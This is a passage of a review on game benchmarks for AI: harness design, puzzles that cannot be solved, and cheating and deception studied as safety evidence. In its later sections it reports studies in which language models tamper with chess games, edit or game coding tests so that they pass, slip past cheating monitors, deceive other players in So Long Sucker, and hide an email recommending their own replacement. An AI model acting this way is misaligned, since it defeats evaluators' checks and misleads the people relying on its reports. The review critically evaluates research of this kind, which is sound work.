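Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but when Battleday and colleagues tested it on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench, it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. The basic harness already preserved reasoning between turns and showed the model the history of the game, so Prime Agent had less to add. The test covered only 20 games, mostly with single runs, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

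A harness called Schema has since given better results. Zeng and colleagues designed it so that the model writes its idea of the rules as a program that predicts the effect of each action. It works in four steps:

- The model writes or revises the program.
- The harness replays every earlier action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, which the model tries to correct.
- The model searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game.
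- The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the program predicts something wrongly.

On the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 in the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. The Prime Agent results therefore don't rule out that other harnesses can help with discovery. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. Because all these games were public, Schema's designers could have examined them while building it.

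Zeng and colleagues also removed one part of Schema at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games in which people had needed the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of earlier actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

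A player can know the rules and still play inefficiently, as happened on one level of LS20. Without the search tool, Opus 4.8 had a program that correctly predicted all 252 actions recorded before the level began, but it had to work out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The complete version, which had the search tool, took 65.

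## Puzzles with no solution and tests that cannot be passed

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models stop solving puzzles altogether once the puzzles reach a certain size. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes, but the researchers still counted failures at those sizes against the models.

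### Six pairs and a boat for three

In River Crossing, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. Because the agents are afraid of losing their clients to rivals, an actor may not be with another agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat for more.

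Critics soon pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) complained that the models had scored zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, though he gave no example of a model recognising one.

The impossibility was already known. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) dates a version about three jealous husbands and their wives to about the year 800. *LLM+AL* (2025) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted in 1998 that with a boat for three, five missionaries and five cannibals can cross but six of each cannot. In that version, cannibals may never outnumber missionaries. Efimova shows that any solution for couples would also solve the missionary version, so if the missionary version is impossible, the couples version is too.

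A search of the reachable positions proves it. With six pairs, each of the 12 people can be on either bank, and so can the boat. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), 2^(2n+1) for *n* pairs, that makes 8,192 arrangements. Most of them break the rule. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because an actor without one would be with somebody else's. A legal arrangement therefore has all the agents on one bank or complete pairs on both. It also makes no difference which actors or pairs are where, only how many. Efimova's list of what the group can reach from the start then has just 17 entries:

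| Left bank | Right bank | Boat | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pairs | nobody | left | 1 |
| 6 agents, 1 to 5 actors | the other actors | either side | 10 |
| 6 agents | 6 actors | right | 1 |
| 4 or 5 pairs | the other pairs | either side | 4 |
| 3 pairs | 3 pairs | right | 1 |

Every legal crossing from one of these arrangements leads to another in the table. The arrangement with everyone on the right bank is not in the table, so no sequence of crossings can reach it.

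The group gets stuck at the last row. Someone has to bring the boat back, and the rule allows only one complete pair or all three agents to do so. If the three agents return, all six agents are on the left again. If a pair returns, there are four pairs on the left, and their four agents cannot cross together in a boat for three. With five pairs in total, there would be only three pairs on the left after a pair returned, and their three agents could cross together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general limits. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four or more any number.

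### What is left of the Apple findings

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with six or more pairs from the revised paper. They explain that these would need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they don't say that the old tests were impossible. They argue that the correction hardly matters, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

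That finding still holds. Three pairs with a two-person boat is the classic puzzle, and Efimova counts 486 shortest solutions. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even with reasoning turned on, typically got only about four crossings right. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with many pairs are rare on the web. This is a weak explanation for failing the classic puzzle, although the version with actors and agents may be less common than the one with husbands and wives.

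The argument over a second puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, is about the length of the answer. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens.

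Lawsen accepts that the models were well short of the limit and suggests that they deliberately stopped early. He quotes an output stating that the model was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first error usually came around move 40 of 255. An answer that was merely cut short would be a correct but unfinished list of moves, so early wrong moves suggest a real fault.

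Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out. Similarly, a model that recognises Nim could write the exclusive-or program. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a method by putting it in the prompt, both for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The models still failed at about the same sizes.

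Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. They report the same decline in puzzles that have solutions, so impossible tests can't fully explain it, although giving up early would be sensible in an impossible River Crossing puzzle. All these results concern models from early 2025.

### Puzzles made unsolvable on purpose

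The River Crossing prompt required a list of moves for getting the group across, so a model had no accepted way to answer that crossing was impossible. Other researchers have since deliberately included unsolvable puzzles and given models credit for identifying them as unsolvable.

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang et al., 2025) contains over 5,000 puzzles from 10 logic games, including Sudoku, altered in three ways. Some are more complex, for example because the grid is larger. Others have unusual features, such as letters in place of digits or extra rules about diagonals. The rest have no valid solution, which tests whether a model notices the contradiction. Models that had top scores on existing tests did much worse on the altered puzzles. Greater complexity caused most of the difficulty, but models also had trouble with small rule changes that made a puzzle no harder.

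Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, measured how often models recognise that a problem has no solution. Their test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. The puzzles include mazes, the number game 24 (combining given numbers to make 24) and Hitori (removing duplicate numbers from a grid). To make a maze unsolvable, they blocked a point shared by every route to the exit, then confirmed by search that no route remained. They also inserted contradictions into problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

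The table averages the results over the six sets of puzzles and gives the mathematics problems separately.

| Model | Solvable puzzles solved | Unsolvable puzzles detected | Unsolvable mathematics problems detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 97.8% | 94.6% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.9% | 91.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 43.2% | 70.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.3% | 42.9% | 14.8% |
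| Qwen3-4B after special training | 69.4% | 95.4% | 40.4% |

Gemini 3 detected nearly all the impossible puzzles but only about a fifth of the impossible mathematics problems. The contradictions in the mathematics problems may have been harder to spot. The model may instead have recognised the original competition problem and given the answer to that, as a player might use the standard strategy in a rule-altered game.

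A detection rate means little without knowing how many solvable puzzles the model wrongly rejects, because a program that always answered "unsolvable" would detect every impossible puzzle. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, detected 85.6% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, so it may simply have rejected most mazes.

The table doesn't show wrong rejections separately, because wrong answers and wrong rejections both count as failures to solve a solvable puzzle. The share of solvable puzzles left unsolved is therefore an upper limit on wrong rejections. This limit is 2.2% for Gemini 3 and 11.1% for DeepSeek, but 56.8% for GPT-5.1.

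Peng and colleagues trained the Qwen models to detect unsolvable problems without rejecting too many others. The reward was 1 for a correct solution or a correct detection, 0 for a wrong answer to a solvable problem, and −0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability *q* that a puzzle has no solution, and expects to earn nothing by attempting it. Its expected reward for answering "unsolvable" is

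q − 0.5 × (1 − q),

which is positive when *q* is above 1/3. The penalty worked only when the training data included unsolvable problems. Without them, models stopped rejecting anything.

After training, Qwen3-4B detected more impossible puzzles and also solved far more of the solvable ones, so its detection rate did not improve because it rejected more solvable puzzles. But it had trained on the same kinds of puzzle, so the improvement doesn't show that it would recognise an impossible puzzle of a new kind.

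### Solvable puzzles that become unsolvable

A player can also make a solvable puzzle unsolvable by reaching a dead end, a position from which the goal can't be reached. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents deal with dead ends in 114 levels of six puzzle games. The agents see screenshots and act by clicking, dragging and pressing keys. The games never indicate that a player has reached a dead end, so an agent has to notice it and restart the level.

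In one of the games, Bolt Unscrew, the player has to release boards by moving the screws that hold them in place. A screw can only go into a free hole, and there are few of them. A player who fills the last one without releasing a board can't make another move.

On the first hard level, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as a verified solution for three moves, removing four boards and keeping two holes free. The solution's next move releases three more boards and opens another hole, but the agent filled its remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries. An evaluation function that counted removed boards and ignored free holes would favour the same kind of mistake.

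Reaching a dead end doesn't necessarily mean a player is playing poorly. The study's one human player got stuck in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 attempts by agents. These shares aren't directly comparable because the human reached harder levels. But the human eventually completed all of them, while no agent finished the hard set.

Zhang and colleagues placed Sol in 24 proven dead ends to find out what agents do once they are stuck. Without a hint, it recovered in only 8. In two thirds of the runs, it attributed rejected moves to its own clicking errors and tried other targets. When they told it that the board required recovery, it restarted in 23 of the 24, and the same message never made it restart a level that was still solvable. Sol was therefore able to restart but had not recognised that it needed to.

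Restarting seldom led to a better plan. Of 45 runs that recovered after a hint, 34 reached a new dead end. Zhang and colleagues then had models retry failed levels with no record of the previous attempt, the full record, or a summary the model had written. No model completed a level in 126 retries. In all 24 of its summaries, Sol attributed the failure to bad clicks or missing information, and it never mentioned that the free holes had run out.

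In LongPuzzleBench, a card explaining the rules raised the share of rules Sol could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%. In DiG-bench, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly every game once it had the rules. The models and conditions differ, but the most likely reason for the difference in results is that LongPuzzleBench requires more planning.

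Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge moves by visible progress and overlook the options that a move uses up. The evidence comes mainly from the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Astra completed every set of levels except the hard Bolt Unscrew set. In the largest level of Nut and Bolt, a sorting game that also has dead ends, it needed 65 changes to the stacks, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts from the same position. But on one hard Bolt Unscrew level, a version of Astra that could also run code got stuck in its first five attempts without removing a board. It succeeded on its eighth attempt, while the human succeeded on the third.

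### What 125 scores of zero turned out to mean

People had completed every level of LongPuzzleBench, so an agent's failure could not be due to an impossible level. Designers of other tests often lack proof that their tasks can be solved. The clearest study of this problem concerns Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks that AI agents carry out in a command-line terminal. A score of zero can have the same causes in these tasks as in games.

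Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 639 tasks and 28,801 trials. On 125 tasks, no agent had ever passed honestly. Three kinds of control run helped to explain why:

- In an oracle run, the software carries out the author's own solution, which should pass.
- A nop run submits an empty solution, which should fail.
- In a cheat run, an agent tries to pass by any available route, which shows what the scoring program might wrongly accept.

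Lue Chee Lip and colleagues then applied a series of checks in a fixed order and gave each task the first label that fitted.

| Label | Condition | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | the author's solution fails | 14 |
| Limited by infrastructure | technical faults account for at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | there is firm evidence that an agent can defeat the scoring program | 4 |
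| Certified unsolved candidate | there is at least one oracle run, and all of them passed | 78 |
| Solvability not certified | none of the above | 21 |

Only 78 of the 125 zeros, or 62%, were therefore reasonable evidence that a task was too hard for the agents. In one of the 78, agents failed all 33 trials, typically writing about 275,000 tokens per attempt. A leaderboard would show the same 0% for a task outside that group in which technical faults ended all 18 attempts before any real work began.

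The 78 tasks are called candidates because the evidence for them is limited. For 53 of them, the only evidence is a single oracle run, in which the scoring program accepted one solution. The program might still reject other correct solutions. Agents might also have failed because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill the task was meant to test, such as installing software.

Similar checks would have prevented the River Crossing mistake. Nobody could have supplied a reference solution for six pairs, so the checks would have flagged those instances before any model attempted them. The checks alone would not have proved the puzzle impossible, which is why the last label in the table means only that nobody has certified a solution. An exhaustive search can determine whether a small puzzle is solvable, but it usually can't do so for an open-ended computing task.

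### Can models tell whether a game is worth playing?

A player might also save effort by recognising that a game does not reward planning, as the designer of Prisoners Four expects people to do. Collins and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their models predicted the results of 121 games and judged how much fun each would be. More than 450 people answered the same two questions, giving about 20 answers per question for each game.

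Reasoning models' predictions of a game's result were closer to people's than those of models that answered immediately. But as the models improved further, their predictions became less like people's. GPT-5's were closer than o3's to the results of optimal play, and further from what people expected. More advanced models did not consistently agree better with people about how fun a game was. Nearly all the models' explanations mentioned how much strategy a game involved, but only about half of Llama 3.1's mentioned whether it was balanced between the players, compared with 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

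Asking about a game's expected result or how enjoyable it is can't identify a game without skill. A fair coin toss and noughts and crosses both have an expected result of zero under perfect play, but the choice of move matters only in noughts and crosses. People may also enjoy a game of pure luck. The models couldn't decline to play. A more direct test would mix ordinary games with games that need no skill, such as the heap from which each player must take exactly one counter, and measure how much reasoning a model uses on each. Collins and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning models used to judge games varied widely and unpredictably, so there may be room for improvement.

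### A checklist for reading a score of zero

- **Ask for a solution that works.** Someone should have run it through the actual scoring program, preferably more than once. In a game, a person or program should have won under the same rules and limits.
- **If nobody has a solution, look for a proof.** Small puzzles allow a search of every reachable position. Without one, nobody knows whether the zero reflects the player or the puzzle.
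- **Check what ended the attempts.** Crashes, time limits and limits on the length of an answer can all produce zeros.
- **See how the scoring treats the answer "impossible".** A test that includes unsolvable puzzles should give credit for it, and should report how often players wrongly reject solvable ones.
- **Find the first mistake.** An illegal third move in a short puzzle suggests a different weakness from a slip after hundreds of correct moves. If the player reached a dead end, the mistake may have come several moves before the game stopped responding.
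- **Look at easier versions.** Failure on the classic three-pair River Crossing puzzle remained informative after the six-pair results had become worthless.
- **Count the attempts.** If a player fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. That is about 26% after 10 failures and 11% after 25, the number of samples per puzzle in the Apple study.
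- **Note the model, its date and its harness.** A zero applies only to the systems and conditions that the experimenters tested.

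## Cheating and deception in games as evidence about safety

The designer of Prisoners Four and Controlled Chaos Chess believes these games show where AI would be unsafe to use. Others have drawn safety conclusions from models that cheated at chess, and from models that misled each other in So Long Sucker, a board game that rewards betrayal. In each case the game is only partial evidence. A model that fails at a game isn't necessarily unsafe, one that cheats when it cannot win may behave well when it can, and one that lies where the rules reward lying may be honest elsewhere.

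### From failure in a game to unsafe AI

The designer argues that if AI can't plan even in a game as simple as Prisoners Four, more computing power won't let it master every well-defined problem. He expects similar failures wherever control can pass suddenly from one party to another, and warns that a system deployed there might fail catastrophically. He also takes hope from Controlled Chaos Chess, reasoning that if instability prevents planning, building some loss of control into AI systems might make them safer.

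Anyone who relies on a program's forecasts needs to know when they become unreliable, and a small game with exact rules would be an easy place to find out. But the designer has no measurements showing that AI plays either game badly, and if planning were useless in these games, people would do no better than AI.

The inference from the games to the real world is weaker still, because the designer names no specific field that works like the games. Companies and armies can rarely rearrange their rivals' assets, as players can in Prisoners Four, and little of what they do can be undone. People who share control of something, such as two editors who keep deleting each other's sentences, can talk, lock the file or ask a third person to decide, while players in Prisoners Four can only make the moves in the rules.

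A system that plans badly in some unstable setting would be less able to carry out a long harmful scheme there, but it might still plan well everywhere else, just as KataGo remained a very strong Go player despite its trouble with rings. Many accidents also require no planning, such as a program opening the wrong valve in a chemical plant. Bad planning can also make a system harder to predict. A beginner can't foresee Stockfish's moves but can be sure that it will win, whereas with a weak player even the result is uncertain.

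In the games, "loss of control" also means that an opponent can move a player's pieces, while in AI safety it usually means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. A system's failure to plan in Prisoners Four is therefore not evidence that it would be easier to switch off.

The designer's warning would be much stronger with evidence from a real task in which other parties keep reversing a system's work. If AI systems did worse than people in both that task and the game, and the same systems did worst in each, the game would be a useful warning sign.

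### Chess against an opponent the models could not beat

A model that can't win by playing may cheat. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, found examples in early 2025 when it set language models against the chess engine Stockfish. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models always played Black and were instructed to win. They entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the software that ran the game. Some got help from a chess engine or tampered with the game itself.

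López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that, over five weeks and hundreds of tests, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek R1 11%. No other model did so without encouragement. o1-preview won 6% of its games by breaking the rules, so roughly one in six of its attempts succeeded.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a Chess.com article, reports that both cheated more than two thirds of the time once the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". This description may have suggested that ordinary moves were pointless, or even that trying to confuse the engine was part of the task.

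The biologist Carl Bergstrom, whom López quotes, objected that calling this cheating treats the model too much like a person. In his view, the model had received a task and solved it with the moves available. López thinks the most likely explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to make only legal chess moves. If they had broken an explicit instruction, he would call it an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make a system act on its creators' values and principles.

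o1-preview's own notes bear on this dispute. *Entries Tagged "chess"*, a page on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes how the model, in a losing position, wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, not necessarily to do so fairly. The critics are right that this was a possible reading of the instructions. But the note also shows that the model's reasoning had raised the matter of fairness and then set it aside because nobody had asked for it. Users rarely list everything they don't want an agent to do, so the behaviour matters for safety whether or not "cheating" is the right word. Palisade's researchers drew a moderate conclusion, which Morris quotes. They thought AI was nowhere near running the world's infrastructure, but worried that companies might deploy it faster than anyone could make it safe.

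A quiz experiment later in 2025, *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, removed the ambiguity about what the instructions allowed by expressly forbidding cheating. OpenAI's o4-mini still tried to cheat in almost every run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated in most. o3 did so in only four runs, and the other models never did. In some runs, a model began to cheat and found the answers, but then stopped, declared the quiz impossible and admitted defeat. The lack of a rule against cheating therefore can't explain all such behaviour, although most of the models obeyed the rule when they had one.

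### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made rule-breaking easier to identify. It took programming tasks from two established test sets, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the model must write a program that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program that follows the specification fails, so any pass means the model departed from the specification, and the ideal score is 0%.

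Some of the altered tasks change one expected answer, and others add a test that contradicts an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests, but had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. LiveCodeBench tasks are short and self-contained, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also found several ways to pass the tests without editing them.

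Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the ways to end a run. The table shows how often models passed tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
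| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions told a model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. But the harness kept sending back failed attempts for a fixed number of turns, so the model couldn't end the run. The option to hand over the task let it stop. Some of the earlier cheating was therefore a response to a setup that, much like the River Crossing prompt, didn't allow "impossible" as an answer. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

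Passing the test proves that the program violates the specification, but not that the model meant to deceive anyone. Programmers sometimes treat a test as a better guide than the specification to what a client wants. In one run, Opus 4.1 justified a wrong program by saying it had to be compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Another Claude model, which was checking the run for cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, so a user might also miss the cheating.

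### Newer models, and tasks outside games

Researchers at Goodhart Labs built a similar chess test in 2026, in which an agent with access to a chess engine plays Stockfish without being told the opponent's name. *CheatBench* (2026) repeated the test with two models and changed one sentence in the instructions. The original sentence described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", and the new one described it as measuring the agent's chess ability with other players. Both models used the engine much less after the change, and Anthropic's Fable stopped using it altogether.

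*CheatBench*'s explanation is that the original sentence demanded the impossible and left the agent unsure what the researchers expected. If so, much of the cheating at chess came from the demand to win. This makes the result less alarming but still a concern, because people also give agents impossible tasks by accident.

Models also take shortcuts in tasks that they could do properly, so impossible demands can't be the whole explanation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The share of solutions that judges classed as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction to keep the solution valid lowered the average by only about 6 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Strict wording nearly ended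 GPT-5's cheating on the short tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, so the effect of an instruction evidently depends on both the model and the task.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026. Each model attempted 20 tasks under six combinations of conditions, for a total of 120 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 runs and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs without touching the file that contained the tests. The three models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the conflict in 72 of 264 cases.

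The same models had also said what they would do in 200 dilemmas. Sol never chose the shortcut, and neither did the two Claude models. An evaluator who only asked models about their conduct would have found no difference between them.

These rates don't carry over well from one test to another. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for reward hacking among tasks that models had apparently passed. In one comparison of 104 tasks, the rate rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for Sol, but Sol's rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 12.8%. Rates generally rose from one release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, when they dropped, most of all on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers did not equalise access to the network or to each project's code history, so some models may have had easier shortcuts than others.

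Counts of cheating can also include honest work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 tasks and searched their runs for suspicious patterns. In one task, every model triggered the same pattern, which the study concludes was more likely ordinary engineering. The study also concludes, from Claude Opus 4.8's runs, that Anthropic has fixed the reward hacking reported earlier in its models. Twenty tasks are weak evidence for that, especially since Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*.

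*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) criticises the Palisade experiment for using a single toy setting. It introduces eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. Every model tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than the newer Claude models.

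Training that rewards successful reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170% in four openly available models tested before and after the training. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, because before this training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

Telling models exactly which exploit to avoid brought the exploit rate close to zero in the sales setting, but helped only slightly with coding. In a setting where one of several files was empty, giving models permission to skip it cut the rate of invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate dropped to 7%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers can't write such precise warnings in practice, because they don't know every exploit in advance.

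The chess result therefore remains a valid warning that some models will break rules to achieve a goal. The danger depends on what else a model can access when it does so, which a chess game in an isolated test environment can't show.

### So Long Sucker

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed So Long Sucker in 1950. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* summarises the rules. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must get help from another player or drop out, and the last one left wins. Players need allies to survive, but the winner eventually has to abandon them.

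In January 2026, the project behind this article had four language models play 162 games, 16 of them between copies of Gemini 3 Flash. Players could send public messages and write private notes. In several games, Gemini offered to look after other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, then announced that the bank had closed. In one private note, it planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and betray Blue afterwards, while publicly inviting Yellow to work together. The mismatch between the note and the message is good evidence that Gemini could write a misleading message to serve a plan.

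Apart Research's *Deception Scales* mainly concludes that deception grows with complexity, based on Gemini winning 9% of the simple games and 90% of the complex ones. But players could send messages only in the complex games, so messaging may explain the difference.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, with messages | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
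| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

Without messages, Gemini's win rate rose from 9.3% in the short games to 70% in the long, seven-chip games, so lying can't explain most of the change. Messages raised Gemini's win rate by about 26 percentage points in the short games and 20 in the long ones, whereas the conclusion predicts a larger gain in the long games. The seven-chip percentages are also consistent with only ten games with messages and ten without, and luck could easily account for the difference between seven wins and nine.

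The counts of deception are no more reliable. The project found 237 "gaslighting" phrases in Gemini's messages by counting four expressions: "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating". But a player who has just kept a promise might also write "as promised". The project also lists 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. It attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS, although that model never wrote a private note.

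### When a false statement may be a mistake

The project later opened the game to the public, and people who tried it reported many faults. Models announced captures and then failed to make them, or congratulated a player on a capture that hadn't happened. One described players as eliminated while all four were still in the game. Illegal moves made chips vanish, which confused models that were counting them. In reply to one complaint, the developer said the public version used lighter models to save money. Nobody has established how much the same faults affected the games between models.

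A model that has lost track of the board will make false statements without intending to deceive. If it fails to make a capture it promised an ally, it may look treacherous when it only misread the pile. Gemini may also have been correcting a real mistake when it told an opponent "you're hallucinating", which the project treats as an attempt to make opponents doubt accurate observations. To distinguish these cases from deception, the project would have to compare each statement with the recorded position.

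A later article, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports that people won 88.4% of 605 completed games against three models. (It gives a total of 698 games, but these 605 and the 146 it describes between models add up to 751.) The article concludes that AI deception works on other AI systems but not on people. Poor play by the models is a simpler explanation. One user reported winning just by capturing whenever possible and otherwise playing on the largest pile. The article also attributes the human wins to the models' habit of attacking one another, not to any special skill at detecting lies.

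### Ability to deceive and readiness to deceive

Even a proven lie in So Long Sucker shows only that a model can deceive when the rules reward it, just as bluffing in poker doesn't show that a player would cheat their friends. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) still make a good case for studying deception in games. They used a text version of Among Us, a game of hidden roles, because most other tests either push a model into lying or give it a deceitful character to play. In Among Us, a model can deceive in many ways over a long conversation and must choose how. But the game still rewards deception, so the results are better evidence of how models deceive than of how often they would do so elsewhere.

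The project argues that Gemini adjusts its honesty to its opponents, because the alliance bank disappeared when four copies of Gemini played each other. The copies agreed to take turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games. The equal win rates don't support this claim, since four identical players would win about equally often however they behaved. The missing bank is better evidence, but it may have disappeared because the copies made similar proposals and found them easy to accept. Researchers could test whether Gemini exploits weaker players by keeping the opponents the same and varying only what Gemini is told about them.

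Other changes would help to separate a model's ability to deceive from its readiness to do so. Researchers could adjust the rules until honest players win as often as liars, or let players decline to make promises without penalty. They could also present the same choices as a negotiation between companies. If a model still misled others under all these conditions, that would be much stronger evidence that it tends to deceive.

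Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues test deception more directly, without a game. A model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. One email recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model's own job. In a second version, the email recommends replacing an assistant for the workplace chat program Slack instead. The score is how much more often the model hides the first version than the second. A model that wrongly ignored both equally often would score zero, so careless sorting would not count as deceit.

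## Whether game results predict ability outside the game

People who treat a game score as a measure of general ability make three inferences, each of which can fail for its own reasons. They infer from the score that the system is good at the game, from its skill that it reasons strategically, and from its strategic reasoning that it will do well outside games.

| Inference | How it can fail | Evidence that supports it |
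|---|---|---|
| From score to skill in the game | The harness, a weak opponent or luck produced the score | Baselines, many games from both seats, more than one harness |
| From skill to strategic reasoning | The system recognises good moves without working out their consequences | Results under altered rules, or inspection of what the system computes |
| From strategic reasoning to general ability | The reasoning works only in games | Game scores that predict results elsewhere, or training on games that improves them |

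Inferring ability from a game score needs care, because a change in how a model sees the game can multiply its score. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. Sol earned an average of 0.3% of the maximum reward from the game's original text, 3.7% from pictures and 11.4% from a grid of symbols that preserved the layout. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 scored 106 in Candy Crush on its own, slightly less than a random player's 116.5. With a harness that helped it read the board and remember earlier moves, o3 scored 647. Both o3 results come from single runs, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

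### What a strong move shows

Ciancarini and Pareschi divide strategic reasoning into nine stages. The table shows how many of their 84 chess studies examined each one. A study can count towards several stages.

| Stage | All 84 studies | The 28 studies of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the board and rules | 30 | 20 |
| Assessing the situation | 43 | 17 |
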